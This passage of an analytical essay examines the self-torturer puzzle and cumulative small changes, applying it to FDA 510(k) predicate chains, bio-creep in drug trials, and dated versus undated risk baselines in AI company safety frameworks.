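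Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997) give the fullest defence of the standard theory in *Self torture and group beneficence*. They deny that neighbouring settings are equally good. In their version, the man has a longer trial period, during which he experiences the settings many times in different orders and describes each experience as "not painful", "slightly painful", "moderately painful" and so on. He then learns how often he used each description at each setting. Since the first and last settings plainly differ, the frequencies must differ between some neighbours. For example, he might have described one setting as "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and "slightly painful" the rest of the time, and the next setting as "moderately painful" 4% of the time.

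A reasonable person would treat this as evidence that the second setting hurts slightly more. He might not notice the difference on any given day, but if he cares about pain, he should count the expected increase against the $10,000. At some setting, the payment will stop being worth the extra pain.

One of Tenenbaum and Raffman's objections is that the man may care only about what he feels now, and the words he would use on other occasions don't show that he feels a difference now. Another is that he might reach settings so bad that he would pay to return to 0 before he reaches one where the next payment isn't worth it. This second objection assumes that there is no single scale of value, which is the point in dispute. On a single scale, the value of his situation could not fall below its starting level unless some step had already lowered it.

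Their example of Barry is harder to answer. Barry has chronic back pain about as bad as one of the dial's middle settings. Researchers make him a one-time offer of $100,000 for an injection that will make the pain worse by an amount he cannot feel. It seems obvious that he may accept, and perhaps that he should. But if Arntzenius and McCarthy are right, one more step isn't worth the money at some levels of pain. Someone at such a level would have to refuse even the one-time offer, because on their theory the value of a step doesn't depend on whether more steps follow.

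One can defend them by reconsidering how much harm a step does. If avoiding a lifetime of agony is worth more than $10 million to someone, then avoiding an average thousandth of it is worth more than $10,000. The pain added by one step also lasts for the rest of his life, and people may call the step trivial because they picture only one moment of it. This makes Barry's refusal easier to understand, but it doesn't make it look sensible, and most readers will probably still think he should take the money.

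The last objection concerns chance. If smoking caused cancer by slowly damaging the lungs, a smoker could reach a point where one more cigarette would do too much harm to be worth the pleasure. But suppose instead that every cigarette gives the same pleasure and carries the same small, independent chance of starting a cancer. The thousandth choice is then exactly like the first, so the standard theory allows a smoker with stable preferences to smoke at every opportunity or never, but not to smoke a few and then stop. Tenenbaum and Raffman find this implausible, because stopping after a few seems a sensible way to enjoy smoking without much risk. A defender of the theory could answer that real first cigarettes offer something later ones don't, such as novelty. That may explain the intuition, but better measurement couldn't find a turning point in their example, because there isn't one.

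### Treating small differences as none

In *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, Voorhoeve and Binmore (2006) agree that the steps can't all be the same. They compare the self-torturer to a meter that registers only whole kilovolts. The meter can't detect most small increases in voltage, but if the voltage keeps rising, its reading must at some point change from 0 to 1.

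Voorhoeve and Binmore then consider a version of the puzzle in which Alice admits that some steps hurt a little, but thinks that $10,000 always outweighs such a slight difference. At setting 10, for example, she has $100,000 and feels no discomfort 82% of the time and slight discomfort 18% of the time. At setting 11, she has $110,000 and feels no discomfort 81% of the time and slight discomfort 19% of the time. According to Voorhoeve and Binmore, Alice uses a shortcut to choose between them. The pain seems about the same at both settings, so she ignores it and decides on the money alone, without asking whether $10,000 is worth one more percentage point of slight discomfort.

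Their example of job applicants, adapted from the psychologist Amos Tversky, shows how the shortcut produces circular preferences. An employer cares most about intelligence, but treats scores within 1 point of each other as equal and then picks the more experienced applicant.

| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 6 |
| Y | 3 | 4 |
| Z | 4 | 2 |

X and Y are close in intelligence, so the employer prefers X, who has more experience. By the same rule she prefers Y to Z. But X and Z differ by 2 points in intelligence, which is too much to ignore, so she prefers Z to X. Tversky got people to choose this way in experiments by arranging options in a series, so that each differed very little from the previous one in the most important respect.

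The shortcut is popular for good reasons. Comparing pain with pain and money with money is easier than deciding how much money a pain is worth, and in most situations nobody has arranged the options to exploit the shortcut's weakness. Voorhoeve and Binmore argue that rational people will revise their preferences once they see what the shortcut leads them to choose.

Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that the self-torturer's error is leaving a cost out of his calculations at each step. With many familiar biases, people recognise the error as soon as someone points it out, but people who understand the self-torturer's circular preferences often still don't know which one to give up. That is a fair point about how to correct the error, but the explanation can still be right, because someone may see that he has left out a cost a thousand times without knowing how large it was on any one occasion.

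### Projects without an exact limit

Tenenbaum and Raffman think the man's preferences are fine and that philosophers have been looking for his mistake in the wrong place. They compare his case to that of someone writing a book, who can choose on a Sunday afternoon between reading one more newspaper article and getting back to work. One article won't prevent her from finishing the book, and at that moment she would rather read. The same is true on most afternoons, but if she always chose the newspaper, she would never finish. Tenenbaum and Raffman call writing the book a vague project because no particular moment's work is necessary to complete it.

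A vague project, such as writing a book, creates one requirement and many permissions. The writer must work often enough over the whole period to finish an acceptable book. At particular moments, she is permitted to work even though she would rather read and that hour isn't essential. If she never finishes, she has acted irrationally over the years, although nobody can identify an afternoon on which she went wrong.

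The man with the device has two such projects, to live relatively free of pain and to have enough money. The first permits him to refuse a payment he would prefer to take. The second rules out refusing every payment, because then he would make no money. He acts rationally if he ends up with an acceptable amount of money and an acceptable level of pain. Barry should take the single injection, because one injection doesn't threaten either of his projects.

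Their theory also explains a variant they call the amnesiac self-torturer. At each setting, this man has forgotten the earlier ones, believes his pain comes from an accident, and has no reason to expect another offer. He accepts every payment and ends in agony, yet he doesn't seem irrational at any point. Quinn's man would seem irrational if he did the same, because he knows each offer is one of a series.

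Critics doubt that the idea of a vague project fits the self-torturer. *Do we have Vague Projects?*, a short essay from 2016, replies that our interest in avoiding pain is graded, not vague. Less pain is always better, and there is no vague level at which pain is low enough. If so, the self-torturer can weigh each increase in the usual way. Elson argues in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* that their case against the standard theory of choice fails for most vague projects and for the self-torturer. If a vague project only gives rise to another sorites argument, he says, it is no reason to change the theory.

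Tenenbaum and Raffman's theory also leaves a practical gap, which they largely accept. They don't believe there is a best place to stop, and their theory permits the man to stop at many settings but doesn't require him to stop at any particular one. They think this is enough, since people who take a break from writing a memo to surf the web usually return to it in time without any method. But plenty of people don't, and they can use the theory to identify their failure only after it's too late.

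### A thousand torturers

So far one person has made all the choices, but in Parfit's (1984) case of the harmless torturers, from *Reasons and persons*, the choices are divided among a thousand people. At first, each torturer turns one victim's switch a thousand times, which puts that victim in agony. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once for every one of the thousand victims. Each victim still receives a thousand increments of current and suffers as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

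Any of the torturers could point out that the victims would feel the same if he had stayed at home. Parfit concluded that the torturers still act wrongly, because an act can be wrong as one of a set of acts that together harm people. Planning is harder here than in Quinn's case, because each torturer controls only one press, while the man with the device can decide where to stop.

Kagan (2011) considers cases like this, in which enough people acting alike produce a bad result although no single act seems to make a difference. He argues that some act must make a difference. If a victim were asked after each press whether he was in pain, he would answer no at the beginning and yes at the end, so his answer must change at some press. Nobody knows which press it will be, so everyone who presses risks causing the harm. If one of $N$ presses triggers a total harm $H$ and each is equally likely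 to be the one, the expected harm of a press is $H/N$, the same as if every press did an equal share.

Nefsky, who calls this the Problem of Collective Harm, objected in a 2011 reply that Kagan's argument doesn't remove the vagueness. When a sensation is a borderline case of pain, a victim may answer no at one press and yes at the next without feeling any different. His changed answer doesn't show that the harm began at that press, because he has to start saying yes somewhere. Insisting that a clear difference between the first and last states requires a clear difference between two neighbouring states assumes what the sorites puzzle puts in doubt.

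*Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms*, a 2013 response to Nefsky, argues that either many acts each do a little harm or a few acts trigger a lot of it, and that the expected harm is about the same in both cases. This is persuasive if pain comes in real amounts, however vaguely people describe it. It is weaker when the harm itself is vague, such as a meadow no longer being wild, because there may be no underlying quantity to divide among the acts.

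The calculation also depends on the person not knowing how close the total is to the threshold. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues against relying on expected consequences in this way, and *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) discusses his example of slack in supply chains. A shopper who knows that a supplier has a large buffer can be confident that one purchase changes nothing, so the average effect of a purchase is a poor guide to the effect of hers. Likewise, if the pain starts at the 500th press, a torturer who knows that only 200 people will turn up knows that his press will cause no pain, while one who knows that exactly 499 others will press knows that his will cause all of it.

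### What follows for a series of approvals

Someone who approves a series of changes may face any of these situations, and they call for different precautions. If every step does a small real harm, as Arntzenius and McCarthy believe, the remedy is to measure better or to pool the steps. With the figures in their example, a researcher would need about 64,000 reports from each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 3.7% and 4% at the usual level of statistical significance. If ten such steps raised the figure from 3.7% to 6.7%, about 850 reports from each end would be enough. Where pooling isn't possible, the approver can at least record "too small for this test to detect" instead of "none", because ten undetected effects might add up to something serious.

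If a single step triggers the harm, a long record of harmless steps is poor evidence about the next one, and averaging the harm over the series hides the jump. The approver should look for the threshold, for example by testing beyond the proposed step before allowing it, and should leave a margin in case the estimate is wrong. Most approvers can't run such tests as safely as the self-torturer could in his weekly trials. Watching for trouble after each step is a good substitute only when the step can be reversed.

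Tenenbaum and Raffman's second kind of smoking is like a series of approvals that each carry an independent 1% chance of the same disaster. No step is worse than the one before, so comparing steps doesn't reveal the growing total risk. The chance of at least one disaster after $n$ approvals is $1-0.99^n$, which is about 10% after ten approvals and just over half after 69. The approver can limit that risk by granting fewer approvals or making each one safer, but not by waiting for a step that looks worse than the last.

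If only the series as a whole is harmful, someone has to decide on the whole series. That means asking at the start which totals would be acceptable, and giving somebody the authority to refuse a step that is unobjectionable by itself. An approver who judges each step without considering earlier or later ones resembles the amnesiac, although the approver is able to consider them.

Approvers will often not know which of these situations they are in. A limit on the total offers some protection in all of them, but a badly placed limit may allow the triggering step or forbid many harmless ones.

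### Why an arbitrary limit can be rational

Suppose that the man with the device is clearly comfortable at setting 100 and clearly in trouble at 400, with no sharp boundary between them. He decides to stop at 150. He has no reason to prefer 150 to 151, which would have been just as good, but he has strong reasons to stop somewhere near there and to choose an exact number. Without an exact number, he would have to rely on the weekly comparison, which always favours going on. A person who must pick one of many equally good options can pick arbitrarily without being irrational, but it would be irrational to pick none because no option stood out.

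Speed limits work the same way. Nobody thinks 51 kilometres an hour is dangerous on a street where 50 is safe. Legislators have reasons to set a limit in that range, and they make it exact so that drivers and police can apply it.

The man keeps to 150 because the argument for 151 is just as good an argument for 152 and every setting after that, not because 151 itself would hurt. If his trials show that setting 300 is much milder than he had thought, he has a good reason to move his stopping point, because he has learned something about the total. The small size of the next step is a bad reason, because he already knew about it when he chose 150.

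Tenenbaum and Raffman would still say, correctly, that stopping at 151 does him no harm. One person with good judgement may not need a firm limit. It is more useful to a group of officials who change over the years and deal with a different applicant each time. An exception for one applicant gives the next a claim to equal treatment, so Bratman's prediction of a slide is more plausible for the officials than for a rational individual.

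An exact limit sometimes forbids a step that would have been fine. If the limit is in roughly the right region, the man loses little by stopping one step early, only $10,000 in Quinn's case. He loses much more if he is so cautious that he stops at setting 1, because he gives up over a million dollars that he could have had while staying comfortable. The choice of region therefore deserves careful thought and evidence, while the exact number matters much less.

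The developer of the seventh release in the earlier example can fairly ask why the limit fell there. Any limit on the total means that some step will be the first one refused, even though it may be no worse than the last one allowed.

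## Medical devices approved by likeness to earlier devices

Since 1976, American law has let manufacturers measure new medical devices against a moving baseline. To sell most devices of moderate risk, a company has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on the market, called the predicate. It doesn't have to prove from scratch that the product is safe and effective. This route is called 510(k), after a section of the statute.

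A new device is substantially equivalent if it has the same intended use as the predicate and the same technological characteristics. If the technology differs, the company must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the difference raises no new kind of safety question. A new kind of device with no suitable predicate can instead go through De Novo classification, as described in an FDA order on a machine-learning radiology device (Federal Register, 2026). Once the FDA grants a De Novo request for a device, later devices can use it as their predicate. High-risk devices are supposed to go through premarket approval, which requires clinical data.

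The 510(k) baseline is formally tied to a date. The FDA letter that cleared SubtlePET, a neural network for PET scans, uses the standard wording, which refers to devices sold before 28 May 1976 or reclassified since. No company was selling neural networks for PET scanners then, and in practice the manufacturer compares its product with a predicate that the FDA may have cleared the year before. That predicate was itself compared with an earlier one.

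### How the differences add up

Suppose a company sells an artificial joint. A second company copies it in a different alloy, a third enlarges the head of the joint, a fourth adds a coating and a fifth removes the plastic liner. Each time, the company compares its joint with the previous one, and the FDA agrees that the change raises no new safety question. Nobody compares the fifth joint with the first. Those two may not be substantially equivalent, even though each joint was substantially equivalent to the one before it, just as neighboring settings on Quinn's dial felt the same but distant ones didn't.

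A chain can also branch, because a manufacturer may cite several predicates. A maker of artificial joints could take the cup from one earlier device and the stem from another, even if no patient has ever had the two together. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, also attributes predicate creep to vague terms. The FDA never clearly defined "intended use" and "indications for use", so its reviewers have applied them inconsistently and cleared greatly altered devices as equivalent to old ones.

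A device can have many ancestors even when its manufacturer cites few predicates. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced 74 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. The typical mesh cited one predicate but had 33 ancestors over about seven generations, and one mesh had 165 ancestors. These counts are underestimates, because the public records often don't identify the earlier predicates.

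### The ancestry of a hip implant

The device with the best-known ancestry is the ASR XL, a hip implant in which a metal ball moves in a metal cup. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) used FDA documents to trace its ancestry back more than five decades through 95 different devices, including 52 versions of the cup and its parts and 15 heads and sleeves. Many of these predicates had never been assessed for safety and effectiveness, and surgeons had stopped using some of them because they performed badly.

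Two months after the clearance, an Australian registry of joint replacements reported that patients with the ASR XL needed repeat surgery unusually often. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients with the implant needed repeat surgery within five years, more than four times the figure for all hip replacements. The manufacturer, DePuy, withdrew the implant in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and worldwide in 2010.

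A device recalled in this way can still serve as a predicate. Rita Redberg, who co-wrote the study, told UCSF (2013) that companies could still claim later devices were equivalent to products that their makers had pulled from the market. A voluntarily recalled device stays eligible unless the FDA formally removes it or a court rules against it. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* gives one estimate that about 4.3% of devices cite a recalled predicate.

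The ASR XL's ancestry shows how little clinical testing a long line of clearances can rest on. The FDA only had to find the device at least as safe and effective as its predicates, which is weak reassurance if nobody knew how safe they were. The ancestry doesn't prove that hip implants got slightly worse 95 times, because it contains no failure rates for the intermediate devices and a manufacturer can produce a bad design in a single step.

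The hip also reached patients through a temporary exception in the law. Congress had always intended premarket approval for devices in the highest risk class, which included the hip, but the law let them use 510(k) in the meantime. In 1990 Congress told the FDA to schedule the end of this arrangement, but the FDA still hadn't finished in December 2012, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Meanwhile, the exception had become the normal route. *Improving the Postmarket Surveillance of Total Joint Arthroplasty Devices* counts 701 hip devices that came through 510(k) between 1976 and 1995, against 34 through premarket approval. The FDA didn't begin to require premarket approval for metal-on-metal hips until 2016.

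### AI devices and their predicates

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 at the end of 2025, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* and the consultancy IntuitionLabs. The FDA warns that the list is not comprehensive. It covers every route to market, but most devices on it used the 510(k) route. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 668 of the 691 devices listed up to 2023 had used 510(k), and that only six of the 691 reported a randomised trial.

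Muehlematter and colleagues studied clearances from 2019 to 2021 in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) and found that more than a third of the AI devices originated from non-AI devices in the first generation. The task the AI performed often changed along the chain of devices, especially in radiology.

A newer count gives a similar share. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) examined all 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. Of these, 159 went through 510(k), and the public summaries of 155 named a main predicate. Of the 141 different predicates named, 50 (35%) were not AI devices. The researchers identified AI predicates from the FDA's list, so the true share without AI is lower if that list is incomplete.

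The typical predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years. At that pace, a family of devices would go through four or five generations in a decade. Predicates that used AI were newer, with a median of 1.9 years on the market.

In the preprint *Beyond the Black Box*, Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024) traced the chains for 98 AI devices that help doctors find or diagnose disease in medical images. All 67 triage devices, which move urgent scans to the front of the queue, went back to a single De Novo device without a mismatch in function. Six detection devices went back to an older device, also without a mismatch.

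The other 25 descended from two devices, QuantX, which looks for breast lesions, and OsteoDetect, which looks for bone fractures. QuantX led to a heart device in two steps. It was a predicate for Koios DS for Breast, which reads breast ultrasound, and Koios was then a predicate for EchoGo Pro, which looks for coronary artery disease on ultrasound. OsteoDetect led in one step to Transpara, which finds breast lesions on mammograms and became the most common predicate for later breast software. BoneView, which finds fractures, also descended from OsteoDetect and was a predicate for software that detects a collapsed lung.

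A program can detect breast cancer well even if its predicate is a fracture detector. But the fracture detector's record provides hardly any evidence of how well the new program reads mammograms, so that evidence has to come from the program's own tests. The FDA sees more than the public summaries, but outsiders often can't see the test results. Almarie and colleagues found that only 49 of the 168 public summaries gave both sensitivity (the share of real cases that the software catches) and specificity (the share of healthy cases that it correctly clears).

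The FDA does stop some large jumps. Innolitics' *How Far Can a 510(k) Predicate Stretch?* ranks devices by how ambitious their claims are, and reports that manufacturers routinely move up one level by citing a predicate, while larger jumps tend to go through De Novo. Innolitics sells regulatory advice, so its analysis needs checking. If the analysis is right, reviewers examine a large change closely but scrutinize the same change less when it is made in small steps.

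### The regulator's case

According to the FDA, clearance depends on more than resemblance to an earlier device. In a statement quoted in AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*, it says that listed devices have passed "a focused review of the devices' overall safety and effectiveness", which includes checking whether the study population was diverse enough for the intended use. When the FDA grants a De Novo request for a moderate-risk device, it writes requirements, called special controls, that later devices of the same type must meet. These work like a fixed baseline because they don't loosen when another product comes out.

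The 510(k) route is also fast. In 2024 the median AI device took 151 days to get through it, compared with 372 days for De Novo. Slow reviews hurt patients because they delay improvements as well as bad ideas, which leaves older devices in use for longer. Most changes to a syringe or a scanner are small, and a full clinical trial for each would use up money and volunteers that could go to studies of harder questions.

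The rule also does not permit a small loss of safety at each step. As with the European transport rule, the danger comes from differences that the tests miss, or from changes in purpose that make the comparison meaningless.

Muehlematter and colleagues found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI part of a device, which gives some support to the FDA's approach. However, a hospital that misses a tumour may never learn that the software should have caught it, so this kind of failure is much harder to notice than a broken hip implant.

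### Bio-creep in drug trials

Drug regulators have faced the same difficulty in a form that is easier to quantify. When a drug already prevents deaths, researchers usually can't ethically give half the patients in a trial a placebo, so they compare the new drug with the old one. A non-inferiority trial tests whether the new drug is worse by no more than a stated amount, called the margin. Researchers may accept a slightly weaker drug because it has milder side effects or is easier to take.

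Suppose a placebo cures 60% of patients, the original drug cures 70%, and the non-inferiority margin allows a new drug to be up to 2 percentage points worse than its comparator. If each new drug is compared with the one before and is 2 points worse, the successors cure 68%, 66%, 64%, 62% and 60%. Each is within the margin, but the fifth is no better than a placebo. Statisticians call this bio-creep. D'Agostino, Massaro and Sullivan raised the concern early in *Non-inferiority trials* (2003).

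This series is very unlikely, though. A trial has to give strong evidence that the loss is smaller than the margin, and at the usual standard a drug that is exactly 2 points worse passes only about 2.5% of the time. The chance of five such drugs passing in a row is 0.025⁵, or about one in 100 million. Smaller losses are more worrying, because a drug that is 1 point worse would usually pass a very large trial, and ten such drugs in a row would also add up to a loss of 10 points.

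Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) simulated the process in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*. Each run tested a first drug against a placebo, then ten new drugs in ten non-inferiority trials. Patients on the placebo had the event that the drug was meant to prevent, such as death, at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the first drug. A new drug passed if its trial showed that it kept at least half of its comparator's benefit over a placebo. They varied how good the new drugs tended to be and how large the trials were, and ran each combination 1,000 times. They counted a drug as ineffective if the event rate on the placebo was at most 1.1 times the rate on the drug, and as harmful if patients did better on the placebo.

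None of the ten later trials included a placebo, so the researchers had to estimate the new drug's benefit indirectly:

$$\hat\theta_{NP} = \hat\theta_{NS} + \hat\theta_{SP}$$

Here $\hat\theta_{NP}$ is the estimated benefit of the new drug over a placebo, $\hat\theta_{NS}$ is its benefit over the standard drug in the current trial, and $\hat\theta_{SP}$ is the standard drug's benefit over a placebo, taken from earlier trials. The sum is valid only if the standard drug still works as well as it did then. Statisticians call this the constancy assumption.

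The table shows, for the smallest trials, the highest percentage of runs in which at least one bad drug got through. The two figures in each row can come from different combinations. Harmful drugs are also counted as ineffective.

| Conditions in the simulation | Ineffective drug approved | Harmful drug approved |
|---|---|---|
| Each drug's effect stays constant | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| The share of patients who can benefit varies at random | 13.3% | 3.1% |
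| That share falls steadily from 95% to 45% | 16.3% | 4.9% |
| The share falls, and the quality of new drugs follows the current standard | 23.3% | 18.8% |
| As in the row above, and the analysis ignores uncertainty about the standard drug | 44.0% | 35.9% |

With constant effects, creep was rare. In most combinations, an ineffective drug passed in fewer than 2% of runs, and larger trials cut the highest rate from 6.0% to 1.0%. One reason is that a new drug became the next comparator only if its estimated benefit was higher than the old one's, so the standard rose and fell instead of steadily declining. The results barely changed when Everson-Stewart and Emerson always chose the comparator that made it easiest for an ineffective drug to pass.

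Creep became common when the standard drug stopped working as well as the old data implied. This could happen if patients who respond to this type of drug no longer join trials because they already have a treatment that suits them. In the extreme case, neither drug helps the remaining patients. The trial then finds the two equal, and the equation assigns the new drug the whole benefit that the old one once had. Larger trials help much less here, and the worst figure was still 10.2% in the largest ones. Adding patients makes the comparison between the two drugs more precise, but it doesn't show that both have stopped working.

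An overoptimistic first trial also did damage. In one set of runs with a falling share, the first trial had overestimated the original drug's effectiveness by more in the series that went wrong than in those that didn't. The first ineffective drug in the bad series typically appeared only in the ninth trial, so an early error can stay hidden for a long time if every later comparison depends on it.

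In real trials, unlike in these simulations, patients don't always take the treatment they were assigned. This is a further weakness, because the two groups look more alike if some patients in each take the other group's drug. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that when 10% of participants switch, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

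The simulations are encouraging for drugs, but less so for devices. Every simulated chain began with a placebo trial, and each later decision used that trial's result. Many device families never had such a trial. A manufacturer also doesn't have to choose the best device on the market as its predicate, so devices lack the safeguard that kept the simulated standard from falling.

### Comparing updates with the last cleared version

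The FDA has a partial remedy for software changes. Under its guidance on when an update to a cleared device needs a new 510(k), the manufacturer compares the updated product with the version the FDA last cleared, not the version just before the update, and considers all the changes since that clearance together. The FDA discusses this guidance in its 2019 paper on AI software.

This stops a company from avoiding review of a large change by splitting it into small updates. But it doesn't limit how much risk the updates can add in total. Suppose ten updates each add 1.5 points of risk, and any total above 2 points requires a new 510(k). The first update needs no review. The second brings the total to 3 points, so the company files, and if the FDA clears the new version, the count restarts at zero. If the FDA clears every filing, then after ten updates it has conducted five reviews and the risk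 has still risen by 15 points. The FDA had five chances to object, which is much better than none, but it assessed a change of only 3 points each time.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

Since the end of 2022, the law has also allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they expect to make, how they will test them and what the effects could be. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without filing again. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and its current final guidance for AI devices dates from August 2025, according to IntuitionLabs. A version for all devices was among the FDA's priorities for the year that ended in September 2026.

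This comes closer than any other device rule to deciding on a whole series at the start, as the man with the dial could. Under the 2024 text of the guidance, which Innolitics reproduces, the manufacturer compares each modified version with the unmodified device and describes the combined impact of all the changes. By law, other companies may use only the version from before those changes as a predicate, so updates under a plan don't move the baseline for them.

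How well a plan prevents drift depends on which version the company uses to set its limits. If each of ten updates may be up to 1.5 percentage points less accurate than the previous version, the plan permits a total loss of 15 points. If every update must stay within 1.5 points of the version that the FDA cleared, the total loss cannot exceed 1.5 points, however many updates follow. AI developers who compare each model with its predecessor face the same choice.

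A plan covers only changes the company can foresee. Few companies had plans at first. Almarie and colleagues found them for 28 of the 168 devices from 2024, although the FDA did not issue its first final guidance until that December.

### Choosing better predicates

In 2023 the FDA drafted guidance advising manufacturers to prefer predicates (the earlier devices used for comparison) that perform at least as well as expected, and to avoid those with unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. This would have counted against some of the worst predicates in a chain. The trade site MedDeviceGuide's *FDA 510(k) Predicate Best Practices* says the guidance was still a draft in mid-2026. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts it on an "under construction" list, along with guidance on the evidence needed for implants and on when a 510(k) should include clinical data.

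Better predicates would improve each comparison but wouldn't limit how far a chain of comparisons can move from the original device. The chain from QuantX could still have led to EchoGo Pro, a heart device, in two steps, because that history doesn't depend on a faulty predicate. The advice could even make the baseline shift faster if companies respond by citing newer devices, which is an advantage when the newer devices are better.

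Under the FDA's alternative Safety and Performance Based Pathway, a manufacturer shows that its device meets set criteria, an approach that Citeline's *Standards, Not Predicates Emphasized In Finalized Alternative 510(k) Pathway* contrasts with direct comparison. Because the criteria don't depend on a predicate's performance, a weak product can't lower the standard for the next one. However, the FDA has to know in advance what to measure and what result is good enough. This is feasible for a bone screw or a urinary catheter, but much harder for software that looks for a disease no earlier program could detect.

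### Keeping a placebo in the comparison

In drug trials, the obvious fixed comparator is a placebo, which D'Agostino and colleagues call the ideal. A trial with three groups (new drug, old drug and placebo) would show whether the old drug still works. The European regulator recommends this design wherever possible, according to *Through the looking glass*. But it is often impossible because giving some patients a placebo would mean withholding a treatment known to save lives, the same problem that led to non-inferiority trials.

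An alternative that requires no new placebo group is to go back to the original data. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on drugs that prevent migraine, proposes basing each margin partly on the placebo-controlled trials that first established the comparator, instead of on its result in a later trial against another drug. This would keep small losses from going uncounted from one generation of drugs to the next.

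Old data can mislead too, as the simulations showed. *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting* describes "placebo creep", in which a drug's advantage over a placebo shrinks over the years. The placebo stays the same, but the patients and the rest of their care change. Keeping a fixed comparator reliable therefore means measuring against it again from time to time, when that is ethical, or at least allowing for some loss of advantage since the last measurement.

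Researchers can sometimes avoid the chain of comparisons. To find out how far they can shorten a course of treatment, doctors could test 12 days against 14, then 10 against 12, and so on until the treatment stopped working. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* instead puts all the lengths into one trial and estimates how the cure rate changes from the longest to the shortest. No step becomes the baseline for the next, so there is no bio-creep. This works because every course length is available when the trial starts, which isn't true of software that hasn't been written yet.

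## Dated and undated baselines in AI company safety frameworks

Before building a model, AI companies can decide what they will compare it with. Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, according to Williams and colleagues, and several of these frameworks include such a baseline. Some give it a year, such as 2021, while others use words like "existing" or "currently available", which can refer to something different after every release.

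In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025), Michael Chen and Jide Alaga reviewed companies' policies and found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used. If a company says its model adds little risk, readers may not know whether the comparison is with a world without modern AI or with the most dangerous model already available. Chen and Alaga worry that a shift towards the second, post-AI baseline could lead to risk creep.

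They recommend that developers say which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and be ready to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. A company can name its baseline in one sentence. Preparing to reduce total risk is much harder, because somebody has to say what total is unacceptable and no single developer controls the total. A company can withdraw its own model, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded its parameters. Developers therefore have to prepare while total risk is still acceptable, and those who look only at the latest increase will see little reason to.

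### One model, two verdicts

Suppose a company tests whether its new model helps novices with a difficult laboratory task that stands in for a dangerous one. Its rule requires strong safeguards if the model raises novices' success rate by at least 15 percentage points. With the new model, 40% of novices succeed. Whether the rule requires safeguards depends on what the comparison group uses.

| Tools of the comparison group | Success rate | Gain from the new model | Strong safeguards? |
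|---|---|---|---|
| Tools available in 2021 | 10% | 30 points | yes |
| Best AI models of 2023 | 16% | 24 points | yes |
| Best open-weight model of today | 34% | 6 points | no |

Let $M$ be the success rate with the new model, $B_{2021}$ the rate with the tools of 2021 and $B_{\text{now}}$ the rate with today's best open-weight model. Then

$$M - B_{2021} = (M - B_{\text{now}}) + (B_{\text{now}} - B_{2021}).$$

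In the example, a company that compares its model only with today's best open-weight model reports 6 of the 30 points and never reports the other 24.

The company can defend either verdict. The 6-point figure is the right one for judging how much safeguards on this model would achieve, because a novice it refuses can download the open-weight model instead. The 30-point figure is right for measuring how much dangerous help novices have gained since 2021.

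The gap between the verdicts looks even wider in relative terms. Novices are 18% more likely to succeed with the new model than with the open-weight one, and 300% more likely than with the tools of 2021. Koessler and colleagues advise against stating limits in relative terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

They also point out that a company whose baseline includes current AI systems must choose whether to count its own or only those of its competitors. Suppose the risk without AI is 10 points, competitors' models add 3, the company's earlier models add 4 and its new model adds 2. The total is 19 points, which is 9 more than without AI, 6 more than with only competitors' models, and 2 more than with all the models already released. A company that leaves its own earlier models out of the baseline can't use the risk they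 added to make the new one look harmless.

Koessler and colleagues find it equally unclear whether a company should count the risk it expects from its competitors' future models in its baseline. If companies do, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. They say that whoever sets a limit has to define a baseline clearly, but they don't choose one for everyone.

### OpenAI's dates

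OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the clearest dated threshold. A model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". OpenAI must then add safeguards before releasing it. The baseline predates ChatGPT, so the help that novices have gained from ChatGPT and its successors counts in full. "Unlimited access" means that OpenAI doesn't count help that a diligent person could already have found with those tools.

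OpenAI also uses a dated baseline, 2024, for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. One sign of the higher Critical level is that OpenAI makes generational improvements in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, for several months. OpenAI's example is a generation in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

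The baseline for OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks has no date. A model reaches the threshold by removing "existing bottlenecks" to scaling up attacks, and OpenAI describes the danger as upsetting the "current" balance between attackers and defenders. In April 2025, those words referred to the bottlenecks and balance at that time. Someone applying the threshold several models later could read "existing bottlenecks" as only those that remain.

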